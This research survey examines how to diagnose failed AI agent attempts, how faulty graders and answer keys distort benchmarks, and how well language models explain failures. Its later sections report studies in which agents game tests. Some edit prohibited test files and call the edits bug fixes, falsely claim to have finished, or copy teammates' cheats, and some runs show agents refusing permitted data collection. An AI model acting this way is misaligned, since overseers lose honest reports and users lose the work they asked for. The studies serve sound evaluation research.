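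The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises, judges an agent by the results of all versions descended from it, because an agent's own score can differ from its descendants' performance. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) also notes this gap. These findings concern the same decision that arises with failed attempts, which is whether to continue from the candidate with the best score so far. They do not transfer directly, because they are about prompts and coding agents rather than attempts at a task.

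None of these studies tested whether building on the furthest of several failed attempts at a task works better than building on another. Until one does, building on the furthest attempt is a reasonable guess for an agent with only one try left. An agent with several tries left can use one to continue the furthest attempt and another to try an approach that none of the failed attempts used. The evaluation prompt in *DoVer* helps with this choice because it has the model record progress and novelty separately. Besides marking milestones, the model states whether the run tried a different method, whether that method is viable and whether it produced the required progress. The record can therefore show that a run with few completed milestones was the only one to try a promising method.

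## How can misunderstanding, poor execution and environment faults be told apart?

An analyst can know which attempt got furthest without knowing why it stopped. In their failures-only desktop prompt, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues list misunderstanding, poor execution and the environment as possible causes, but they do not define these terms. Two analysts could therefore agree on every event in a trajectory and still choose different labels.

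### Definitions

These definitions separate the causes of a single error:

- Misunderstanding: the agent pursues a goal other than the one the task sets. Even if every action worked as the agent intended, the attempt would fail.
- Poor execution: the agent has the right goal, but its plan or one of its actions is wrong.
- Environment fault: the agent takes a correct action, and the action does not have its normal effect.

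In one OSWorld task, the agent was told to add a note reading "APP" to a slide and make the background purple. Kimi K2.5 changed the background correctly but added the note as a comment, while the grader checked for text in the speaker notes. Each action worked as the agent intended, so the failure was a misunderstanding, though the wording is arguably to blame because "note" can mean a comment or speaker notes.

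A false belief about anything other than the goal counts as poor execution. For example, an agent that saves a file in the wrong folder because it has lost track of its location still has the right goal.

The "normal effect" of an action is what the software does for anyone who takes that action, whether or not the agent expected it. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) describe a medical-records tool that returns only part of a patient's history by default. Agents often treated that part as the full history. The tool worked as designed, so this was poor execution, even though the simplest repair was to have the tool report how many records remained. Similarly, when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed only the look of the desktop and its time zone, the average success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, although a correct action would still have worked.

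Missing ability explains why an agent keeps misunderstanding a task or executing it badly, so it is not a fourth cause. An analyst can test for it by giving the model only the failed step. Song and colleagues tried this after an agent collected a list of customer-service handling times and miscalculated the average. When they gave the model only the list, it consistently got the average right. They conclude that the other material in the agent's input had distracted it. If a model also fails the isolated step, giving it a calculator or replacing the model will probably help more than advice.

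Comparing results across models gives weaker evidence about why an agent failed. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini in the TaskWeaver agent framework. On web-crawling tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 16.67% of the time and GPT-4o mini 50%. In the logs, GPT-4o produced valid plans and then stopped to request confirmation or refused to collect data from a website, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain those failures.

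*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) scores plans separately from their execution to distinguish bad plans from bad actions. If an agent plans well but rarely completes the task, the problem is probably in carrying out the plan.

### One missing file, several causes

Suppose a sales workbook is open, and the instruction is "Add up the sales for each region and save the totals as totals.csv on the Desktop". The attempt ends with no such file on the Desktop and scores 0. At least four different trajectories could lead to this result:

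| Cause | What the agent did | Evidence that separates it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Put the totals on a new sheet, saved the workbook and declared the task done | Its reasoning describes the new sheet as the finished result | Restate the goal: a separate file with this name in this folder |
| Poor execution: omission | Calculated the totals and declared the task done | Its plan includes a CSV file, but it never tried to save one | Keep the method, then save and check that the file exists |
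| Poor execution: wrong place | Saved totals.csv in the Downloads folder | A search of the disk finds the file | Save to the full path of the Desktop |
| Environment fault | Gave the correct save command with the correct path | The disk is full, or the same command fails when a person runs it | Repair or restore the machine and keep the strategy |

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) uses a similar example. If an agent never tries to save a report, or if its save command fails, the file will be missing, but the two failures need different corrections.

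The misunderstanding and the omission are the hardest to tell apart, because neither trajectory contains an attempt to save a CSV file. The agent's reasoning often shows which one occurred. If the reasoning wasn't saved, an analyst can give the same model the instruction in several fresh sessions and ask it to list what must exist when the task is complete. If the lists repeatedly leave out a CSV file, misunderstanding is the better explanation.

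Error messages help identify only some faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a survey respondent distinguished syntactic failures, which break an expected format and often stop the program, from semantic failures, where the output is valid but wrong for the task. An agent that successfully saves the wrong content will see no error. The absence of error messages in a trajectory therefore makes misunderstanding a somewhat more likely explanation, though software can also report a successful save when the file was lost.

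The best test for an environment fault is to run a known solution from the same starting state. Huang and colleagues run this test on every task they build, requiring that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. They also audited nine environments in which every agent they tested had failed, and the reference solution passed in all nine. A permanent environment fault therefore cannot explain those failures. A temporary fault could, because a reference run will often succeed even if the server times out once in ten requests.

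An analyst without a reference solution can still replay the suspect action by itself, such as by running the agent's save command on a fresh machine. This doesn't require knowing how to solve the whole task, so the test is available even when every attempt has failed.

Repeated failure does not show on its own whether the environment or the agent is at fault. If the disk was already full in the saved starting state, every attempt will fail in the same way, but so will every attempt by an agent that always misreads the instruction. Huang and colleagues therefore build "sibling tasks", which keep the condition thought to trigger the error but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. If an agent omitted a CSV file after analysing data, a sibling task might require a JSON file after a database query.

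The researchers attribute an error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings tested, with a minimum of three. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 94 had enough siblings. The error met this standard for 20 of those, recurred less often for 26 and did not recur for 48. The test shows whether a lesson is likely to apply elsewhere, so an explanation that fails it may still be correct for the original trajectory, for example if an oddly named column triggered the error.

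Inferring the cause of a failure from the fix that worked is also risky. One OSWorld task is to use Google Scholar to add a row about the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet. With the original instruction, the success rate was 0%. Some agents added no row, some entered the wrong paper or link, and others got stuck on the web. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instruction to specify the columns, the rule for choosing a paper and the address of LeCun's profile, and the success rate rose to 100%. The rewrite may have corrected a misunderstanding, but the address also let agents avoid search errors, login pages and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. Because the rewrite changed all of this at once, its success does not show which problem had caused the failures.

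### How published taxonomies divide failures

Researchers have built many taxonomies of agent failure, but few sort failures by these three causes. Song and colleagues analysed 142 failed trajectories by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 in five kinds of work, including airline bookings and file management. They divided each task into subtasks, marked the first one that failed, and identified six failure modes in three groups. In exploration failures, the agent does not gather the information it needs. These made up 27% to 30% of failures, depending on the model. In exploitation failures, the agent has the information but uses it wrongly, and in resource exhaustion it runs out of turns or tokens (the units of text a model processes).

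Lu and colleagues ran 34 tasks with three agent frameworks and two models, and 104 of the 204 runs failed. Three researchers read the logs. They first agreed to sort failures by phase: planning, execution or response generation. Each then proposed more specific causes, and they settled on 19 through discussion.

In *Diagnosing with Insights* (September 2026), Bi, Gao and colleagues listed ten failure modes under reasoning, control flow and action. They drew the list from failed trajectories and earlier taxonomies, then created 303 test trajectories by inserting these failures into successful runs. The test trajectories can test a diagnostic method, but they cannot show which failures are common because each type appears about equally often.

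The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published by Cemri and colleagues in 2025, classifies failures in teams of agents. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that it covers 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks and has 14 failure modes in three groups. According to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), system design accounts for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%. *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages differ between revisions, so other citations of MAST may give different figures.

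*AgentDebug* introduced AgentErrorTaxonomy (2025), which sorts errors by the part of the agent where they arise: memory, reflection, planning, action or system-level operations. The project's code repository, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists 200 annotated failures (100 from ALFWorld, 50 from WebShop and 50 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants).

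The next table applies four of these taxonomies to five failures, using the closest published category in each case.

| Failure | Cause as defined above | Song and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Bi and colleagues | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates the requested file but fills it with different content | Misunderstanding or poor execution, depending on the agent's goal | Exploitation: user instruction following | Execution: flawed code | Reasoning: instruction unfollowing | System design: disobeying the task specification |
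| Stops before saving a file it knew it needed | Poor execution | Exploitation: user instruction following | Execution: flawed code | Control flow: premature termination | Verification: premature termination |
| Repeats a failing step until the limit | Poor execution | Resource exhaustion | Planning: failed self-refinement, or response: maximum rounds exceeded | Control flow: step loop | System design: step repetition |
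| Looks for a file in the wrong folder | Poor execution | Exploration: state awareness | Execution: environment setup | Action: execution failure | No clear match |
| Sends a valid request that times out | Environment fault | No clear match | Execution: environment setup | Action: execution failure | No clear match |

All four taxonomies cover ignored instructions and agents that get stuck, but they group these failures differently. Stopping early is a control-flow failure in Bi and colleagues' taxonomy and a verification failure in MAST. The groupings differ partly because Lu and colleagues sort failures by when they occur, while Song and colleagues sort them by how the agent handled information.

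None of the four begins by separating the agent's mistakes from faults in its environment. Bi and colleagues use "execution failure" for timeouts and network problems, but also for invalid input from the agent. Lu and colleagues put opening a nonexistent file under environment setup, even though the agent may have invented the filename. Song and colleagues say they study agent–environment failures, but most of their examples come from environments that were working normally.

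The word "system" is similarly ambiguous, because it can cover the agent's own errors. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) includes tool calls that the software cannot parse among its system-level errors, although the agent wrote those calls, and *BenchTrace* (2026) uses "system failures" for format errors in the agent's output. The "reasoning" group in *TRAIL* (2025) is just as broad. It includes task misunderstanding and misread tool output, so one cannot tell from the label alone whether the agent had the wrong goal.

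Knowing the category of a failure may do little to help the next attempt. In a case from Lu and colleagues, an agent could not find a column because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to retrieve the whole row, got an empty table and continued until it reached the maximum number of rounds. "Maximum rounds exceeded" correctly describes how the run ended, but the useful advice would be to print the exact column names first.

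More specific categories can preserve such details. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into eight broad categories and, separately, into smaller groups with similar causes. The 264 failures in the "incomplete" category were spread across 163 of those groups. In one type, the agent planned a call but never made it, and in another it kept researching until the run ended without writing the file. But there is no obvious natural number of failure types, because the number of groups depends heavily on the method. The same 961 failures formed 505 groups under a rule that kept each group tightly similar, and only 23 without it.

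### Which error in a chain is the root cause?

One error often leads to others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain in which a tool error leads to a reasoning error as the agent tries to recover, and then to an infinite loop. An analyst who looks only at the loop would diagnose poor execution, even if the tool error was an environment fault.

The first visible error can mislead too. Suppose an agent has 20 steps for the spreadsheet task:

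- At step 4, it adds up the wrong column. It notices and corrects this at step 6.
- At step 8, it saves totals.csv in Downloads, believing that it is in the Desktop folder.
- At step 13, it sees that the file is missing from the Desktop, decides that the spreadsheet program is broken and begins to reinstall it.
- At step 18, it empties Downloads to free some space, which deletes the file. Two steps are too few to recreate it.

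The first visible error is at step 4, but it did not affect the result. Researchers use at least three definitions to choose among the other errors.

The first uncorrected error is the earliest error the agent never repairs, which here occurs at step 8. Song and colleagues use this definition when they mark the first failed subtask and ignore slips the agent corrects.

The decisive error is the one that best explains the outcome. Step 13 is a good candidate, because the agent could easily have searched for the file and moved it. Bi and colleagues define the decisive error this way and have a model choose it from a list of candidates.

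The point of no return is the step after which the attempt can no longer succeed, here step 18. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* uses this definition for AgentRx, a diagnostic tool. The accompanying paper, *AgentRx*, contains 115 failed trajectories in which people marked a "critical failure step".

We can compare the definitions by imagining that we restart the agent many times from its state after each step and measure how often it succeeds. Suppose the success rate is 80% before step 8, 60% after it, 15% after step 13 and 0% after step 18. Step 8 is the first uncorrected error because it begins the lasting decline, step 13 is the decisive error because it produces the largest drop, and step 18 is the point of no return because the rate reaches zero there.

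For a task with no recorded success, this measurement may show very little. If the agent misunderstood the goal at the start and never reconsiders it, the success rate may be near zero from every step. The rate then has no drop to find, so looking for a single bad action would be a mistake.

The usual test for a root cause is whether the attempt would have succeeded without the fault, but this does not always identify a single error either. Saving the file correctly at step 8 would have been enough, but so would searching for it at step 13. The choice of which error to report should depend on how someone will use the diagnosis. The next attempt starts on a fresh machine, so the most useful advice is to save to the full path of the Desktop. For other tasks, step 13 offers the more general lesson of looking for a missing file before trying to repair the program. Someone supervising a live attempt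 needs a warning before step 18.

Bi and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed trajectories in which human annotators marked the faulty step. In one trajectory, the annotators marked step 4, where a web-browsing agent opened a page of search results but did not extract the details it needed. Bi and colleagues regard this as a plausible stage of exploration. By steps 11 and 15, the agent was repeatedly clicking on the same page without gaining any information, even after receiving more detailed instructions. The run ended when a content filter blocked a request.

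Depending on the definition, the advice could be to extract more from the search results or to stop repeating an action that changes nothing. The content filter might need a repair that the agent cannot make. But the agent was already stuck when the filter stopped it, so the attempt would probably still have failed if only the filter had been removed.

### Can a single label describe interacting causes?

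Failures often have several causes, and a single label identifies only one of them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows multiple labels for this reason, and Huang and colleagues record each error in a run separately.

A failure label can correctly identify one problem but miss others that appear only after it is fixed, as results from Song and colleagues show. On 30 medical tasks, GPT-4.1 failed 11 times, and 10 of these were labelled navigation failures, meaning that the agent had not found all the necessary records. After the researchers improved the tools, there were no navigation failures, but the agent now read more data, and four attempts ran out of resources. Another attempt broke a rule of the task.

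One defense of single labels is that a label only has to lead to the right remedy. In this case it did, since total failures fell from 11 to 5 and the researchers could then diagnose the rest. By this standard, two causes need separate labels only if they call for different responses.

The broad category of a failure is sometimes not detailed enough to choose a fix. When LLM agents handling airline bookings broke the rules, some made prohibited changes, while others told customers that permitted changes were impossible. Song and colleagues made the booking tool reject prohibited changes, but this could not help the agents that never attempted permitted changes. To address that second failure, the researchers added a note to each reservation on whether the agent could modify it.

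The reply is less convincing when every attempt has failed and the reward is binary. Suppose an agent has misunderstood the spreadsheet task and the disk is also full. Good feedback corrects the goal, the agent tries to save the CSV file, and the score is still 0. An analyst who looks only at the score may discard correct advice. The analyst also has to check whether the specific behaviour changed, in this case whether the agent tried to create the file. It is also sensible to keep a list of other suspected causes, as Bi and colleagues' system does by retaining every candidate error, with its evidence, until the final choice.

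### Does a remedy matched to the cause work better?

Lu and colleagues propose a controller that identifies the root cause of a failure and then chooses a response. It would make a new plan after a strategic error, call a specialised tool after a local execution fault, and stop the run if the same error kept returning. They leave building it to future work.

Song and colleagues tested matched remedies, although they changed the environment rather than the feedback. Besides the changes to the medical and airline tools, they sorted the results that tools return and combined actions that usually occur together. On the 150 tasks used for the analysis, GPT-4.1's failures fell from 53 to 32. Across all three models, the average success rate rose by 11.8 percentage points on these tasks and 7.0 points on tasks outside the analysis.

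The breakdown by category suggests that matching remedies to failures may have mattered. Song and colleagues had no remedy for failures to follow the user's instructions, and these rose from 7 to 11 for GPT-4.1, while all other failures fell from 46 to 21. Part of that rise probably came from attempts that had previously failed at an earlier point for another reason. The researchers did not test mismatched remedies, so it is unclear how much the matching helped.

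Evidence about written feedback is less direct. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed up to five retries, average success rates were 4 to 10 percentage points higher with specific feedback from the simulated user than with a bare message that the attempt had failed. This supports giving specific feedback, but the simulated user also knew what the grader expected.

The closest comparison is Ge and colleagues' TravelPlanner experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17 of the 180 queries with lessons organised by error type and 10 with Reflexion. The difference could be due to chance, or to the extra information the lessons drew from other tasks, rather than to how they were organised.

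Error types can also guide training. *Role-Agent* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had a model identify the failure modes in its unsuccessful attempts, then practise on tasks with similar failure modes. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way succeeded on 90.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.7% for the strongest competing method. But the training also rewarded the model for predicting the results of its actions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of sorting failures. None of these experiments gave an agent advice meant for the wrong cause, which would most directly measure how much a correct diagnosis contributes.

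## What if the task or its grader is at fault?

The diagnoses so far assume that a correct attempt would have passed. That is false if the task is impossible, the instruction omits something the grader checks, or the grader fails correct work.

### Why repeated failure points to the task

Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the task is faulty, and the effect is stronger for a capable agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and impossible to pass. A strong agent finds 90% of the tasks manageable and 5% very hard, while a weak agent finds 45% manageable and 50% very hard. On each attempt, either agent has a 60% chance of passing a task it finds manageable and a 5% chance of passing one it finds very hard.

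By Bayes' rule, the probability of each explanation is its starting share times the chance of the observed failures, divided by the sum of these products. For the strong agent after ten failures, the products are:

- manageable task: 0.90 × 0.4^10 = 0.0001
- very hard task: 0.05 × 0.95^10 = 0.0299
- faulty task: 0.05 × 1 = 0.0500

They add up to 0.0800, so the probability of a faulty task is 0.0500/0.0800, or about 62%.

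| Failures in a row | Probability of a faulty task, strong agent | Probability of a faulty task, weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 7% |
| 5 | 51% | 11% |
| 10 | 62% | 14% |

Ten failures in a row almost rule out bad luck on a manageable task. If the strong agent fails that often, the task is almost certainly one of the few that are very hard for it or one of the equally few that are faulty. The weak agent finds half of all tasks very hard, so its failures are poor evidence that a task is faulty.

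The strong agent's figure climbs quickly and then levels off, because attempts fail 95% of the time on a very hard task and 100% of the time on a faulty one, so running more attempts is a slow way to tell the two apart. Running a reference solution is faster, since the failure of a valid solution suggests a fault in the grader or the environment. But even if the reference solution passes, the grader may still fail other correct solutions.

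### Audits of graders and answer keys

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, had this weakness. The agent receives the code and a description of a problem, and its change must pass tests it cannot see. The tests come from the human developers' fix, which therefore passes them.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

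The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one description covers a single bug, but the tests check the fixes for three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's summary gives 59.4% as the share of problems with tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the 54.3% with narrow or wide tests.

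OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. If they were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed, compared with 59% of the problems selected because o3 often failed them. The true difference is probably smaller, because some of the unaudited problems may also be flawed. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, but that review did not remove these faults.

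Another model's success doesn't prove that a task is sound either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark.

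Answer keys written by experts can be wrong too. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answer was correct in every such case. With web search, its final score was 49 of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, whose solution involves some play on the wording of the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts found broken evaluations when they regraded leading physics benchmarks.

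Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per problem, so they did not study repeated failure. But their result follows the same logic as the invented example. When an agent makes few mistakes, errors in the answer key can account for most of its apparent mistakes.

### Rewriting instructions from the grader's code

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how much agents improve on OSWorld when the instruction states what the grader checks. They gave GPT-5 each original instruction, the first screenshot, the task's configuration and the code of its grading script. GPT-5 then had to identify requirements that the instruction didn't make clear and add them, while keeping a conversational tone and giving no step-by-step procedure. Three agents attempted both versions of the tasks:

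| Agent | Single-run success, original | Single-run success, rewritten | Success in all three runs, original | Success in all three runs, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.454 | 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.612 | 0.673 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 | 0.555 | 0.357 | 0.382 |

The rewritten instructions added exact file names, formats, folders and numbers of items. An agent normally lacks this information because it cannot read the grading code. A user could supply some of it, such as where to save a file. Other requirements exist only because of how the script was written, and no user would think to mention them. In the visa-machine task, for example, the rewritten instruction requires three addresses instead of five and forbids any other text. The agent's score rose because the instruction now contained the grader's mistake.

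The gains in the table therefore combine two effects, which the researchers do not separate. Some rewritten instructions clarified what the user had meant, while others described how to satisfy a faulty script.

Even with the code available, GPT-5 sometimes misread what a grader required. One user wanted to brighten a dim image, but the grading function had "brightness decrease" in its name, and GPT-5 rewrote the instruction to ask for a darker image. The researchers corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand. Twenty had made the task impossible, and five had made it trivial, for example by including the web address the agent was supposed to find. A model that diagnoses failures from trajectories and a score of zero has much less information to work with.

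### What reflection does when no honest solution exists

The reflecting model may invent a fault in the agent's conduct. In another OSWorld task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" and turned off the setting that controls dimming. The grader checks a different setting, the inactivity timeout, so the attempt scored 0. The simulated user, which had the expected result, told the agent, "You changed the wrong setting." The agent then changed the timeout and passed.

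That feedback raised the score, but it treated following the instruction literally as a mistake. A model without the expected result would have to guess why the attempts failed. The failures-only prompt would steer that guess toward agent error, because it calls for errors to avoid and doesn't list a faulty grader among the possible causes. On the dimming task, the model could easily pick out a harmless step and tell the next agent not to repeat it.

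The other risk is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested four OpenAI models on tasks where a model could earn a high score only by gaming the task. In one task, the model had to make a checklist of unfinished work look complete. After each low score, the researchers prompted the model to reflect on how to do better, and it tried again with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context.

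GPT-4o mini gamed the checklist in 2% of these runs but never in 10,000 separate single attempts. The other three models almost never gamed it on a single attempt, but did so in up to 97% of runs with reflection. The 10,000 attempts make it unlikely that reflection increased gaming only by giving the model more tries. However, the models also saw their scores, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from the written reflections.

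Coding tasks provide more recent evidence. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. An agent that follows the specification cannot pass, so every pass counts as cheating. On one set of repair tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, although it had been told to stop and explain any flawed tests.

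Zhong and colleagues also compared allowing one submission with allowing up to ten, where the agent learned which tests had failed. Averaged over the models, repeated submissions raised the cheating rate on the impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. They also raised the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026) used a similar design with newer models. It used 20 small Python tasks, and one of each task's five tests contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. When the prompt described repeated failure and criticism, the combined rate for these three models rose from 68% to 86%. That comparison was exploratory. The planned comparison, which combined repeated failure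 with a threat of shutdown, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The agents that cheated usually recognised the problem. Counting two models added later, they acknowledged the conflict between test and specification in their reasoning in 97% of the cheating attempts, but explained it clearly in their reports in only 30%. A more accurate diagnosis would therefore have changed little in these tasks. It helped to add a sentence telling the agent to follow the specification, leave the contradictory test failing and report the conflict. With that instruction, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, and they reported the conflict in 279.

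Comparative failure analysis may carry a further risk, because it shows the model several failed attempts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on coding problems with one faulty test and could read their teammates' earlier submissions. When six teammates had submitted honest code that failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Agents may infer from several honest failures that honest work will not pass. A correct warning reduced cheating. After one agent cheated, 54 of 84 agents running GPT-5.6 Luna also cheated, but this fell to 18 of 84 when an honest agent posted that the test was faulty and restated the rule.

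Vaid also found that 72 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. A system that sorts attempts by score would classify that cheat as a success. The task would no longer count as all-failed, and later feedback could include a step-by-step plan based on the cheat.

The problem also occurs without deliberately contradictory tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unseen coding problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems, where an agent is also most likely to fail every attempt.

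### Declaring a task infeasible

In the invented example, the strong agent's chance of passing on the next attempt without new information is about 48% after one failure, 8% after five and 2% after ten. If an attempt costs 72 cents, the average for GPT-5 in the 2025 experiments, an eleventh attempt makes sense only if success is worth more than about $37.

An agent can save tokens by recognising an infeasible task early, but many models do this badly. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) created 1,036 infeasible tasks by taking solvable ones and removing the tools that every successful agent had used. Human reviewers confirmed that about 95% of a sample were infeasible. Nine models had to decide before starting whether they could do each task. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Continuing until failure used 2.3 to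 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

Having one model plan the task before another calls any tools reduced these errors, and it can expose a missing tool sooner. Qwen3.5-122B alone wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks. When it planned and GPT-OSS-120B acted, the rate was 2.6%. The rate excludes feasible tasks, though, so a system that always stopped would score a perfect 0%.

*CURA* (2026) reports results for a feasibility check that runs before a desktop agent starts work. The check stopped 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks in OSWorld and no feasible ones. A correct refusal cost less than one cent, while a missed infeasible task cost 37 cents on average. In all seven missed tasks, the agent falsely claimed to have finished, so an analyst reading those trajectories could easily mistake an impossible task for careless work.

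Agents can also give up too early. When Chandra and colleagues turned off web search, GPT-6 Astra failed four of the 50 physics problems, wrongly rejecting two of them as impossible. It solved both with web search. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents could end an attempt by flagging the task for a person. This option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a relatively small loss on solvable tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

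A refusal is easier to check if it names the obstacle. *TREK* (2026) includes 267 impossible travel requests, such as a trip that requires a flight no airline offers or one with a budget below the lowest possible price. An agent gets full credit only if it gives the right reason. The same rule would be useful after repeated failure, because "there is no direct flight between these cities" is much easier to check than "this task is impossible".

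These experiments mostly test whether an agent recognises an infeasible task at the start or during a single run. They do not show whether the agent would judge this better after reading several of its own failed attempts.

### Asking the user or requesting an audit

If the instruction is ambiguous, asking the user may take less effort than another attempt. In the font task, the agent could have asked whether the new default should apply to one document or to all of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include simulated users who can answer such questions, and their retry experiment supports specific feedback from a user. But the user's answer cannot fix a faulty grader. A person who wanted the screen to stop dimming might have been satisfied with the attempt that scored 0.

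If the user confirms that the result is right and the score is still 0, the grader needs an audit. Agents can help, as they did in a later review of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the review. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigating agents then ran tests and looked for repeated failures, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks identified as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and identified 249 as broken.

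OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Some of the broken tasks have weak tests that let incomplete solutions pass, so not all of them cause failures. The best model passes 80.3% of the benchmark. Even if every task it fails were broken, the tasks it passes would still include some that the engineers identified as faulty, making up at least 14% of the benchmark. A review of only the tasks with no successes would miss these.

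An agent that suspects the grader is wrong should be able to request an audit but not change the grader. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Qwen3.7-Plus edited the test file in 18 attempts, although its instructions prohibited this. In one report it described the edit as fixing a bug, and the test was in fact wrong. But an agent allowed to repair tests could give the same explanation for changing a test that had correctly failed its work, so someone else has to decide whether to change the test.

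## How often do language models diagnose a failure correctly?

Even when the task and the grader are sound, feedback can mislead an agent if the model that writes it misreads the failed attempt. A diagnosis has to determine whether something went wrong, at which steps, and why. *BenchTrace*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests models on each of these questions separately. It also tests whether an agent avoids a mistake it has seen in an earlier attempt.

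### The annotated episodes

The benchmark contains 1,821 annotated episodes (attempts) from six tasks. Four of the tasks take place in simulated worlds: the Jericho collection of text adventures, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, and BabyAI, in which an agent navigates a grid. The other two are shopping for bundles of products and planning trips for groups.

The researchers ran several models and agent frameworks on each task. When an agent stopped improving, a person pointed out the failure so that the agent could get further and make new mistakes. The researchers kept only episodes with a failure not already in the collection, so the dataset covers many kinds of failure but does not show how common each one is.

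It groups them into three classes:

- System failures are actions in an invalid format, such as an empty command.
- Strategy failures are poor plans that play out over a range of steps, such as walking back and forth between two rooms.
- Operation failures are wrong actions at a single step, such as repeating a command that the game has just rejected.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each annotated every episode. For each failure, they gave a range of steps, a specific failure mode and a one-sentence cause. They also marked a failure as core if it ended the attempt or blocked a large gain. If either model marked a failure as core, a human expert settled any disagreement about it.

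The two models often disagreed. Even among failures that both called core, their agreement on the steps, measured by F1 (1 when every range has a match), ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across the tasks. Their agreement on the failure mode, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.23 for BabyAI to 0.64 for web shopping. The researchers call agreement generally high, but 0.23 is low, and on such tasks the answer key depends heavily on the expert.

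### Detection, location and explanation

The researchers tested two models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1. Each received a single failed episode, with no successful one for comparison.

| Question | Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something go wrong? | Accuracy | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| At which steps? | Overlap of the model's ranges with the true ones | 0.460 | 0.569 |
| At which steps? | Coverage of the true ranges | 0.487 | 0.542 |
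| Why? | Correct failure mode | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Why? | Score for the one-sentence cause | 0.597 | 0.754 |

Overlap is the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in either. If a failure spans steps 10 to 19 and the model names steps 15 to 24, the ranges share 5 of 15 steps, an overlap of 0.33.

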